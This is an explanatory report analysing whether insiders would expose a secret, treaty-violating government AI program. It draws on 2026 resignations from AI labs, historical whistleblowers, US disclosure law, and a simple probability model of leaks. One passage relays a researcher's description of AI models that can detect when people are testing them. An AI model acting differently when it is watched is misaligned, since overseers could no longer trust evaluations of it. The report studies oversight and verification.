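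The letter's cautious wording also helped. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people), called the letter decent but complained that it played down the danger, because "emerging risks" could refer to hacking incidents or to the end of humanity. The blog thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but considered this a strength, because people with different beliefs could all sign. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants the option of an agreed slowdown, but weaker evidence that they expect a catastrophe.

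Some signatories' comments show that fear of AI can coexist with fear of a foreign rival. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported tools for slowing down but thought that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, feared that an arms race with China would lead governments to take terrible risks. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed out that China had shown interest in cooperating on safety. These three might react differently to news that their own government was secretly breaking an agreement. Given Moore's conditions, an official could most easily justify the breach to him by arguing that the other side had cheated first.

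Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private or specialized systems, beyond independent scrutiny. A secret program would raise a similar problem. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Both comments suggest that some AI workers who want a slowdown would distrust a government that exempted itself from it.

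The letter still falls far short of disclosure. Its signatories looked to the US government to help solve the problem, as the right to warn signatories had looked to regulators. If that government signed a treaty and then broke it, the letter's signatories might feel betrayed, but they might also be slow to believe the government had broken it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Three people who signed the July letter by name had resigned in protest by the end of October. Two of them, DeepMind researchers Kirsch and Liguori, left over military work. The third, 27-year-old Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, quit on September 8 and explained why in seven posts on X.

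Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. His job was to make AI more capable, whereas Leike and Sharma had worked on making it safer, so he is more like the people a secret program would most need. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Some critics have said he was at Anthropic for only six weeks, but he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there four months, which matches a start in May.

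He accused both employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He was referring to AI that could design and train its own successors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he thought people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilization. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger well but had convinced themselves that they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

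Coxon also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026) reproduces some of these posts. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but thought no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He said he was leaving the industry and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

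Coxon revealed little that was confidential, although news reports called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so. He also described models that can detect when people are testing them, which AI companies had already discussed in public. His most revealing claim was about executives' opinions, which he said they expressed more frankly in private.

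Coxon gave a fuller explanation to *New York Magazine* a month later. As 不懂经 relays it, he made up his mind after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. Some people in the discussion no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope for international cooperation. Coxon had assumed that society would take charge of the problem as superintelligence approached. He also feared the company's next models, or at least the generation after them.

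He told the magazine about the mood of that conversation but is not known to have released the plans themselves. Still, his decision depended on learning about them. Need-to-know rules could prevent such a conversation by keeping a pretraining researcher out of strategy discussions.

### Serving staff agree

Within a day, two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic had publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the probability of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that the probability was a personal estimate and that many serious researchers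 would give a far lower one. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, and that many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down." He stressed that he was not speaking for his company. He thought that developers kept going because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would misuse the technology or build it less safely. He added that developers could nudge AI systems toward better behavior but could not robustly align them.

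A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account broadly accurate. OpenAI's Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and international coordination, and two of the company's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, compared with about 1 million for Sharma's resignation. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's warning was not new. paddo attributes the reaction to Coxon's colleagues, arguing that their support turned a resignation into a disclosure. That is an overstatement, because they mostly confirmed beliefs. The closest they came to disclosing a fact about the company was Hubinger's admission that it had no plan for superintelligence.

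The support shows how much corroboration can matter. A lone report from a departing worker is easy to dismiss as a grudge or a misunderstanding, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The confirmation made his short stay much less important. Colleagues on a classified program could not corroborate a report in this way, because confirming it would itself be an unauthorized disclosure, so inspectors should infer little from their silence.

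### Anthropic's response

Neither company immediately replied to questions from the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On September 13 Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Anthropic is not known to have disciplined Hubinger or Marks.

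The day before that interview, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which discussed some of the same dangers. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon was willing to consider a temporary ban. paddo argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem in order to keep control of the response, and that he gave up nothing by agreeing. Amodei could answer that he had asked for government help in July, and that if Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would take the lead. The disagreement is mainly about what one company can achieve by restraining itself.

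Skeptics noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and that several AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. paddo concludes that Coxon had briefed the newspaper under an embargo, which is normal for anyone who wants publicity. Planning the release does not make his claims less true, but it suggests that he had help, or at least time to prepare. A worker on a secret program would have trouble seeking either without alerting security staff.

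The political effects of Coxon's resignation are hard to separate from events already under way. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator, but Sanders had been working on it before Coxon quit. OpenAI had already halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August because of the hacking incidents. On August 28 it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

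### Why the leavers lost trust

Most of the people *New York Magazine* interviewed had known about the risks before they joined. According to 不懂经, what changed was their trust in the companies and their leaders. One interviewee, Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was less worried about extinction than about the pain AI could cause workers as it changed the economy.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, partly on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He thought the two companies justified the AI race differently. OpenAI emphasized the benefits of AI, which gave it a reason to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic emphasized the risks, but needed to believe that its competitors, including OpenAI and China, were irresponsible. Coxon made a similar point to Axios, describing what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI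 and China.

These accounts come from people who had decided to leave, so they may be harsher than a typical employee's. But Marks, who stayed, also said developers were driven partly by fear of less responsible rivals. A government could use the same fear more effectively, because it can show its staff secret intelligence about what a rival is doing, and they cannot easily check it. This is evidence for the loyalty view, since it suggests that people who are terrified of a technology can still build it if they believe the alternative is worse.

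David Robinson complained more about how OpenAI worked than about its rivals. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026, he described leaving the company after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities and overseen safety reports on 12 frontier model releases. He thought frontier labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He wrote that OpenAI instead tended to release a product, then find and fix its problems, and that he and his colleagues hurried from one release to the next with no time to think about fundamental changes.

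This kind of time pressure could also keep people quiet on a secret program. Coxon and Robinson took months or years to conclude that they had to leave, and a worker with a deadline every few weeks may put off deciding whether to leave until the project is finished.

Several of those who resigned had first tried to change things from the inside. Kokotajlo told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. This treatment probably frustrates objectors in the end, but the hope it gives them can delay a resignation for a long time.

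### The argument for staying

Hubinger and Marks believe their employer, Anthropic, is helping to build something that could kill everyone, but they continue to work there. Marks said he does safety research at the company because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. The reasoning is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better if worried people help build it. If they all resigned, the company would replace them with people who worried less, and safety researchers would lose access to the most capable models.

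In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise from its safety policy to halt development if it could not control the risks. It made the same argument for its own decision, saying that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make everyone less safe. Coxon left because he no longer accepted this argument.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against taking jobs at AI labs. It warns that pressure to advance the technology distorts what lab employees think, do and say. It also argues that refusing to work on making models more capable does not solve the problem, because most of the labs' safety work either enables further scaling or provides an excuse for it. Kokotajlo describes a related danger as a moral debt, in which people do something risky now and promise to use the power they gain for good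 later.

People can also have emotional reasons for staying at a lab. Coxon said that staying was a way of coping with powerlessness, because watching the next model being trained made people feel a little safer. A researcher warned Kokotajlo that he would be nobody once he left, and asked who would protect him.

Nobody can easily test whether employees who stay are right to do so. Safety teams have produced useful research, some of which might not exist if they had left. But outsiders cannot observe what the companies would have done without them, and employees whose advice is ignored still have the same reason to stay another year.

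Workers who stay in a secret program despite safety concerns are probably more valuable to anyone trying to detect it than those who resign, since they still see what happens inside. But their reason for staying may also discourage them from talking. A person who stays to make a project safer would lose that influence if security staff caught them speaking to an inspector. They might wait to talk until they had given up hope of changing the project, and a state could delay this by giving them a safety team and a respectful hearing.

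### What leaving costs

A resignation over safety can show that a person is willing to pay for a principle, but the price varies a great deal.

| Person | Job before leaving | Main public concern | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led the Superalignment team at OpenAI | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Led policy research at OpenAI | Companies should not check their own work | Founded an auditing organization |
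| Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Human wisdom is not keeping up with human power | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining research at Anthropic | Companies are racing to superintelligence | Said he would leave the industry |
| David Robinson | Led work on OpenAI's preparedness framework | Safety work is too rushed | Published an account in *The Atlantic* |

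Leike continued to work in frontier AI, so his long-term loss may have been small. Coxon gave up more, leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, when the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The size of his grant is not public, and he still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also criticized. Axios contrasts him with other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested shares.

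Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk, but he kept his equity in the end. People with valuable shares and skills can afford to quit, so their resignations are weaker evidence of courage than the salaries they gave up might suggest. None of the five people in the table risked prison by leaving, so their resignations show only that some AI workers will give up money and status over safety.

### What leavers can still reveal

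People who resign lose access to later secrets, and how much this matters depends on what outsiders need to know. Coxon criticized OpenAI four months after leaving, and the company had started training a more powerful model by then. He could describe its culture but had no direct knowledge of the new project. He also left Anthropic before it trained the models he feared most.

The movement of researchers between companies partly offsets this. Leike and Wu both left OpenAI for Anthropic, where they gained access to a new set of secrets. Someone who left a classified program over its purpose would be less likely to join another, and the government could withdraw their clearance.

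However, the most important fact about a secret program is that it exists. A former employee could still report its location, staff or purpose long after leaving, if the project had not moved or ended. Technical details would go out of date much faster. Resignations also make inspectors' work harder over time, because each one removes a person with doubts. Those who remain would be more comfortable with the project and less likely to report what it did next.

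### How common objection is

The evidence from 2026 suggests that resignations greatly understate how many people are worried, even though famous ones could have the opposite effect because contented employees rarely announce that they are staying. The three labs in Trask's comparison had about 26,000 employees between them, so 20 public resignations over safety in a year would amount to less than 0.1 percent of staff. About 4 percent signed the July letter on its first day, and Marks describes concern as strongest among senior staff.

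Fear of catastrophe was widespread before the recent incidents. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore less unusual than the reaction to it suggested.

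Public cases show what objectors can safely say better than they show how many objectors there are. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that she had held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of whom she already knew, about their hopes and fears for AI. People who talk frankly in such conversations may still be unwilling to sign a letter, let alone reveal a secret.

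The number of people who left quietly is also unknown. Some may have objected strongly but stayed silent to protect their careers, shares or former colleagues. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements probably kept others silent.

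## How a classified program differs from a company

Moving AI work from a company to a classified program would change who could disclose it and the consequences they would face for doing so. Six of the eight main differences make disclosure less likely.

| What changes | In a company | In a classified program | Chance of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Many staff joined before a disputed project began | Objectors decline, fail the vetting or leave | Lower |
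| What each person knows | Staff often hear about other teams' work | Managers divide tasks so that few people see the whole | Lower |
| Contact with colleagues | Staff can use forums, petitions and the press | Staff cannot organize openly | Lower |
| Penalty | A lost job, lost equity or a lawsuit | A lost clearance or prison | Lower |
| Who benefits | Regulators, the public and sometimes competitors | Possibly a rival state | Lower |
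| The official justification | Staff can compare it with public information | Officials can cite secret intelligence and present the program as the safe option | Probably lower |
| The wrongdoing | Often a lawful product that some staff consider risky | Possibly a plain breach of a treaty | Higher |
| Workplace norms | Labs often tolerate criticism | Recruits from the labs may bring that habit with them | Somewhat higher |

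Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so a count of six against two does not settle the matter. The best evidence comes from earlier secret weapons and surveillance programs.

### Who joins and who leaves

Public dissent makes it easier to keep objectors out, because a recruiter can look up the names on a petition. Most people who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development gave their names. But they included some of the field's leading scientists, so recruiters might have to accept a few known doubters to get the people they most want.

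People who leave a classified program on principle may still keep its secrets, as Joseph Rotblat did. He had gone to Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The Soviets were then an ally, and Rotblat felt that this betrayed them. He left that December. He knew that the bomb was nearly finished and what Groves had said about its purpose, but he told neither the Soviets nor the public.

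Security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could disprove most of it, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, yet forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York.

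Rotblat also described why colleagues with doubts stayed after the German threat had gone. Most often they were curious whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. An AI researcher could easily feel the same curiosity about a training run.

Rotblat's silence is weaker evidence about a program that breaks a treaty, because no treaty banned the bomb, the war was still going on, and the obvious foreign recipient of a disclosure was Stalin's government. He later took a different view of secrecy, and in his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995) he called for whistleblowing to become part of scientists' ethos.

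### What each person can see

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program shows how far a state can divide up knowledge. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, concludes that even on the military's General Staff, probably only a few people knew about the program when the leadership decided to expand it around 1970. It was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal under international law. Even managers in its civilian branch, Biopreparat, were not cleared to know about high-level decisions.

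Despite the barriers, Biopreparat's scientists learned some of the military's plans from officers they worked or socialized with. An AI program would probably have similar leaks between teams, especially if it had to solve problems quickly.

Technical staff who maintain computer systems can see across these divisions. Edward Snowden had worked as a systems administrator and was an NSA contractor when he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. The documents described the mass collection of phone and internet records, including some collection that began soon after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Many of them covered programs he had no part in running. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in exile in Russia, which later made him a citizen.

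A secret AI program would also need people to run its computing clusters, storage and internal networks. They might notice an enormous training run even if nobody told them its purpose. US agencies tightened their monitoring of insiders after Edward Snowden's leaks, so copying as many documents as he did would probably be harder now. But a worker could report that a project existed without copying anything.

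### Objecting together

Secrecy does not always prevent colleagues from objecting as a group. In 1945 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago branch formed a committee, chaired by the physicist James Franck, to consider the consequences of using the bomb against civilians. They sent their report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, in June, two months before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

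The Chicago scientists already had clearances, worked in the same place and kept their objections within the government. Officials at Los Alamos stopped Rotblat from discussing his reasons for leaving with anyone. A modern program might reduce disclosure by giving staff a forum for criticism, since critics may then feel that someone is listening. Forbidding staff to discuss the subject might also reduce disclosure, because each critic may assume that nobody else has doubts.

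A company employee who is angry about a contract can sign a letter and feel that they have done something. People isolated in a classified program lack that outlet. A few might go straight from silence to disclosure, but more would probably stay silent.

### From lost equity to prison

Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to remain free to criticize OpenAI. Someone who exposed a classified American program would risk years in prison. No single law bans every disclosure of classified information, explain Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*. Prosecutors rely mainly on the Espionage Act of 1917, along with several narrower laws. The most relevant offenses are:

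- Willfully giving national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, with a maximum of 10 years in prison.
- Giving such information to a foreign government, party or military force, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum is life in prison or, in some cases, death.
- Giving classified information, as a government employee, to a foreign government's agent, with a maximum of 10 years.
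- Taking classified documents to keep them in an unauthorized place, with a maximum of five years.

The death penalty is available when the information directly concerns, among other things, nuclear weapons or "any other major weapons system or major element of defense strategy." A prosecutor could argue that a secret AI program fits that description.

The law is less clear about reports to an international inspector. An inspection agency is not obviously a foreign government, party or military force, so the harshest offense might not apply. But the inspector would not be entitled to the information, so the 10-year offense probably would. A worker who reported a treaty breach would find it hard to deny that the information could help a foreign nation, since such a report is meant to inform the treaty partners. In 1941 the Supreme Court read similar wording in the act as requiring bad faith,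 so a defense lawyer could argue that the worker acted in good faith. However, Mulligan and Elsea report that no defendant has been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified a leak.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019) points out that leaking classified information does not always violate the Espionage Act, because classified information is not necessarily national defense information. But courts tend to defer to the government on whether information qualifies, and few workers would want to risk prosecution to test the question.

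Punishment can also reach people who have left the country. Mordechai Vanunu, a low-level technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, secretly photographed the plant while he worked there. In 1986, after leaving his job and going abroad, he gave the photographs to *The Sunday Times* with details of Israel's nuclear arsenal. According to Amnesty International (2016), agents of Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, abducted him in Italy and took him back to Israel.

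After a secret trial, a court sentenced Vanunu to 18 years for treason and espionage. He served the full term, the first 11 and a half years in solitary confinement. Amnesty International reports that on his release in 2004 the authorities barred him from leaving Israel or contacting foreigners. The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel* describes a later high court ruling that kept him in the country because he still had secrets and wanted to reveal them.

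Vanunu said he acted out of conscience, so severe penalties do not deter everyone. But Israel had not joined the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and his disclosure did not lead to inspections at Dimona. Israel has still not officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

A government can also outlaw a disclosure after it has been made. When the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov exposed a secret chemical weapons program in the early 1990s, the prime minister signed a secret decree that retroactively made his disclosures a crime, according to *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, an article in the journal *Demokratizatsiya*. A worker on a secret AI program therefore could not be sure of the penalty for speaking out, even after reading the law.

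### Authorized channels in the United States

Cleared workers have lawful ways to report wrongdoing. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes the rules for the 18 organizations in the US intelligence community. The rules cover contractors as well as federal employees. Workers can report lawbreaking, mismanagement, wasted money, misuse of official power or serious, specific threats to public health or safety. They can tell a supervisor, the head of the agency, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence or the congressional intelligence committees.

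A worker who wants to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress normally goes through these steps:

1. The worker complains to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and sends a credible one to the agency's head.
3. The agency's head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the worker can contact the committees directly. The worker must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions on protecting classified information.

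An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a lie to Congress about an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. Officials might therefore dismiss a researcher's complaint that a secret AI program was reckless, but they would find it harder to dismiss evidence that the program broke a treaty or that someone had hidden it from Congress.

The program might also fall outside these rules, because they apply to intelligence activities and a project run by a research office in DOD or the Department of Energy might not count as one. Its staff would then depend on other laws, such as the one that protects federal contractors' employees.

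A dispute over one such definition delayed a complaint to Congress in 2019. An intelligence employee had complained that President Trump pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden, and the intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers said the call was not an intelligence activity. The acting director of national intelligence did not send the complaint to Congress until the White House had released a record of the call. Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority to decide what is urgent.

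The channel still depends on officials who may have an interest in delay. In May 2025 someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It took until February 2, 2026, to reach the "Gang of Eight," the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings. According to a letter published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), the copy was heavily redacted, and Gabbard had still not told the complainant how to contact the committees securely. Officials also withheld the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege.

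The complaint may have had little merit. It alleged that Gabbard had withheld access to classified information for political reasons, and the inspector general at the time found that the allegation did not appear credible, according to the Associated Press (2026). PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* reports that Gabbard's office denied holding up the complaint. But a worker with a stronger case would use the same channel, and a secret AI program could make a lot of progress in nine months.

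Protection against retaliation is also limited. It first covered intelligence employees in 2012 and contractors in 2018. Snowden said the official channels offered no protection to someone in his position, and DeVine confirms that contractors had a reporting process but no specific protection from reprisals. Today a worker can ask an inspector general and then an outside panel to review a reprisal, but the agency's head can reject their recommendations. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, by the government watchdog POGO, calls legal protections toothless without independent enforcement. It also objects that workers must alert their agency before going to Congress. The intelligence act in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists no section on whistleblowers in its table of contents.

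Telling Congress can still be useful. The astronomer Martin Rees said that the failure of the X-ray laser, a Cold War American weapons project, would never have come to light if scientists had not told Congress about it (Physics World's *Nobel prize winner calls for ethics oath*).

None of these protections covers a worker who gives classified information to a journalist or a foreign government, even with a good motive. The law protects reports only to particular people who can lawfully receive secrets. International inspectors are not among them, though Congress could add treaty inspectors when approving an AI agreement.

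### Rivals and the safe option

A worker who reports a secret program to a treaty partner may also be informing a rival of their own country. They could reduce the harm by revealing the project's location and size but not its algorithms, though they would still have to believe that their country was in the wrong. In the surveys, foreign threats mainly strengthened the willingness of people who already favored defense work, and those are the people a secret program would try to hire.

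Officials can make that harder to believe by telling staff that the other side is cheating. The United States announced the end of its biological weapons program in 1969, and reporters watched it destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial. Yet Soviet scientists had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists told Zilinskas and a coauthor that they had found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Researchers on a secret AI program would hear such claims about a technology that is easier to hide than a weapons laboratory.

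Officials could also tell staff who fear advanced AI that the program is the safest place to build it. They could promise better security than any company has, more time for testing and no pressure to release a product. Hubinger and Marks stay at Anthropic despite their fears, partly because they want worried people to help build the technology. If a government made the same argument, it could win over some of the people most likely to disclose a reckless project.

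The argument might backfire if the promises proved false. Safety researchers would notice if managers ignored their test results, and misleading statements were among the things that most angered Google employees during the Maven protest. Still, such a discovery may change little. At Los Alamos, most of Rotblat's colleagues kept working after their main reason for building the bomb had disappeared.

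### When the program breaks a treaty

A treaty that banned large training runs would make one type of project plainly wrong, which would give a worker firmer grounds for objecting than a personal opinion about risk. A company's staff, by contrast, can argue for years about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest test of this idea, and the result is discouraging. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. By then the government was already expanding its program, which Zilinskas says violated international law for more than 20 years. Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. The first known defector, Vladimir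 Pasechnik, did not come forward until 1989, about 17 years after the Soviets signed.

Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013). He knew about work on genetically engineered germs but revealed it only after he defected to Britain during a trip to France. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the defection to late October 1989, though Zilinskas puts it in March. Pasechnik described a program ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He escaped prison but gave up his country and his position, and spent years answering questions from the British.

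This is strong evidence against the idea that a program with thousands of staff will soon leak. It is weaker evidence about a democracy, because Soviet citizens could not travel freely and had no independent press or legislature to approach. Pasechnik talked once he was somewhere safe, which fits the circumstances view. Offers of asylum would help only AI workers who could get abroad, and a secret program could restrict its staff's travel.

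The response was also slow. Britain shared the information with the United States, but President George H. W. Bush did not raise it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, when they met that December. Both men had urgent business, including the future of Germany. The British and American ambassadors formally protested in May 1990, and in August the Soviet foreign minister was still denying that the weapons existed. Western experts first visited the sites in January 1991. The public did not learn Pasechnik's name until The Spectator (1993) printed it.

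A government that receives a tip about a secret AI program could keep the tip secret to protect the source or avoid disrupting some other negotiation. An insider who wants to stop the project quickly therefore has a reason to go to the press instead, but journalists cannot demand an inspection.

The Soviet case offers some support for the idea that recruits bring their norms with them. According to Zilinskas, all insider disclosures about the program came from its civilian branch, while the military officers who ran it have only issued denials. But the civilians may also have had more contact with foreigners and less to fear. A secret AI program staffed from frontier labs would resemble the civilian branch more than the military one, and many of its recruits would be used to criticizing their employers. However, lab norms also include keeping confidences, as Turner did at Google, and recruits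 might adapt to a stricter workplace within months.

### Why famous cases mislead

The four cases vary a good deal in how long the secret lasted and what exposure achieved.

| Person | Age of the program | Whom he told | What happened to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat | About 2 years | Nobody outside it | The United States used the bomb in 1945 |
| Mordechai Vanunu | Almost 30 years | A newspaper | It apparently continued |
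| Vladimir Pasechnik | About 17 years | The British government | Russia's president ordered it to stop in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed |
| Edward Snowden | Almost 12 years | Journalists | Congress ended the bulk collection of American phone records in 2015 |

Like Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, these people are a selected sample. Three are famous because they disclosed something, and Rotblat is famous because he was the exception among the scientists at Los Alamos. The table omits programs that never leaked, so it may understate the usual time to exposure. It may also overstate that time, because a secret that leaks in its first month may never become a program that historians remember.

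Some people who did disclose are also missing from the public record. Ken Alibek left Biopreparat in 1992 after 17 years and, as he recounts in *Biohazard*, gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program. The Federation of American Scientists mentions other defectors who have never been publicly named. The known cases can therefore show that disclosure is possible under harsh conditions and how it can harm those who disclose, but not how often people do it.

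### Beyond the United States and Britain

Nearly all the evidence about AI workers comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. The protests, open letters and resignations took place at American companies, including Google's laboratory in London. The surveys of AI workers also drew mostly on people in North America. Jungherr and colleagues included China, but they surveyed the general public.

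None of this is direct evidence about AI workers in China, the country that American proposals for an AI agreement most often concern. A Chinese researcher might fear advanced AI as much as Coxon does but have no safe way to say so, so a lack of public protest would reveal little about private opinion. The Soviet case suggests that insiders in a closed state may talk once safely abroad, but it involved a different country, technology and period.

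If American insiders are more likely to talk than Chinese insiders, a treaty that relied heavily on whistleblowers would expose American violations more often than Chinese ones. American negotiators would then have a reason to insist on inspections and technical checks as well.

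## A worked estimate of how likely a disclosure is

One person can expose a secret program even if everyone else is loyal, while staff who doubt the program but stay silent do not expose it. The chance of exposure therefore depends less on the average AI worker's attitude than on how many people know the secret and how likely the least loyal few are to reveal it. Simple arithmetic shows how these factors combine, but nobody has measured the inputs, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

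### The basic formula

Let N be the number of people who understand what the program is, t the number of years it runs, and p the chance that any one of them discloses it in a given year. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − p. If everyone decides independently, the chance that all N people stay silent for t years is 1 − p multiplied by itself N × t times. The chance of at least one disclosure is the remainder:

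1 − (1 − p)<sup>N × t</sup>

A program with 500 informed people would be close in size to the group of 529 contributors Meta named for Llama 3. If p, each person's chance of disclosing in a given year, is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one disclosure is 39 percent in one year and 92 percent in five. If p is 0.01 percent, those chances fall to 5 percent and 22 percent. Both values of p are illustrative. Managers would struggle to tell the two workforces apart, because at least 99.9 percent of people in either one keep the secret in any given year.

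Doubling the number of people has the same effect as doubling the number of years. For 500 people over five years, a disclosure becomes more likely than not once p passes about 0.028 percent, or one person in 3,600 each year.

### The least loyal few

In a real program, some people would be much more likely to talk than others. Suppose that 490 of the 500 people each have a 0.01 percent chance of talking in any given year, while the other ten each have a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one disclosure within five years is then 94 percent. If all 500 had a 0.01 percent chance, it would be 22 percent.

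These ten people are 2 percent of the staff but account for about nine-tenths of the risk. Making the other 490 perfectly loyal would lower the five-year chance of a disclosure only from 94 to 92 percent. A poll showing that 98 percent of the staff supported the program should therefore do little to reassure the people running it.

### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to estimate p is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He wanted to show that supposed scientific hoaxes, such as faked moon landings, would involve too many people to stay hidden. He assumed that everyone involved tried to keep the secret, that each person had the same small chance every year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak was enough.

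Grimes then took three real scandals and estimated how many people were involved and how long each secret lasted. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by the time each one came out, which gives a value of p for each case.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance program that Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
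| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

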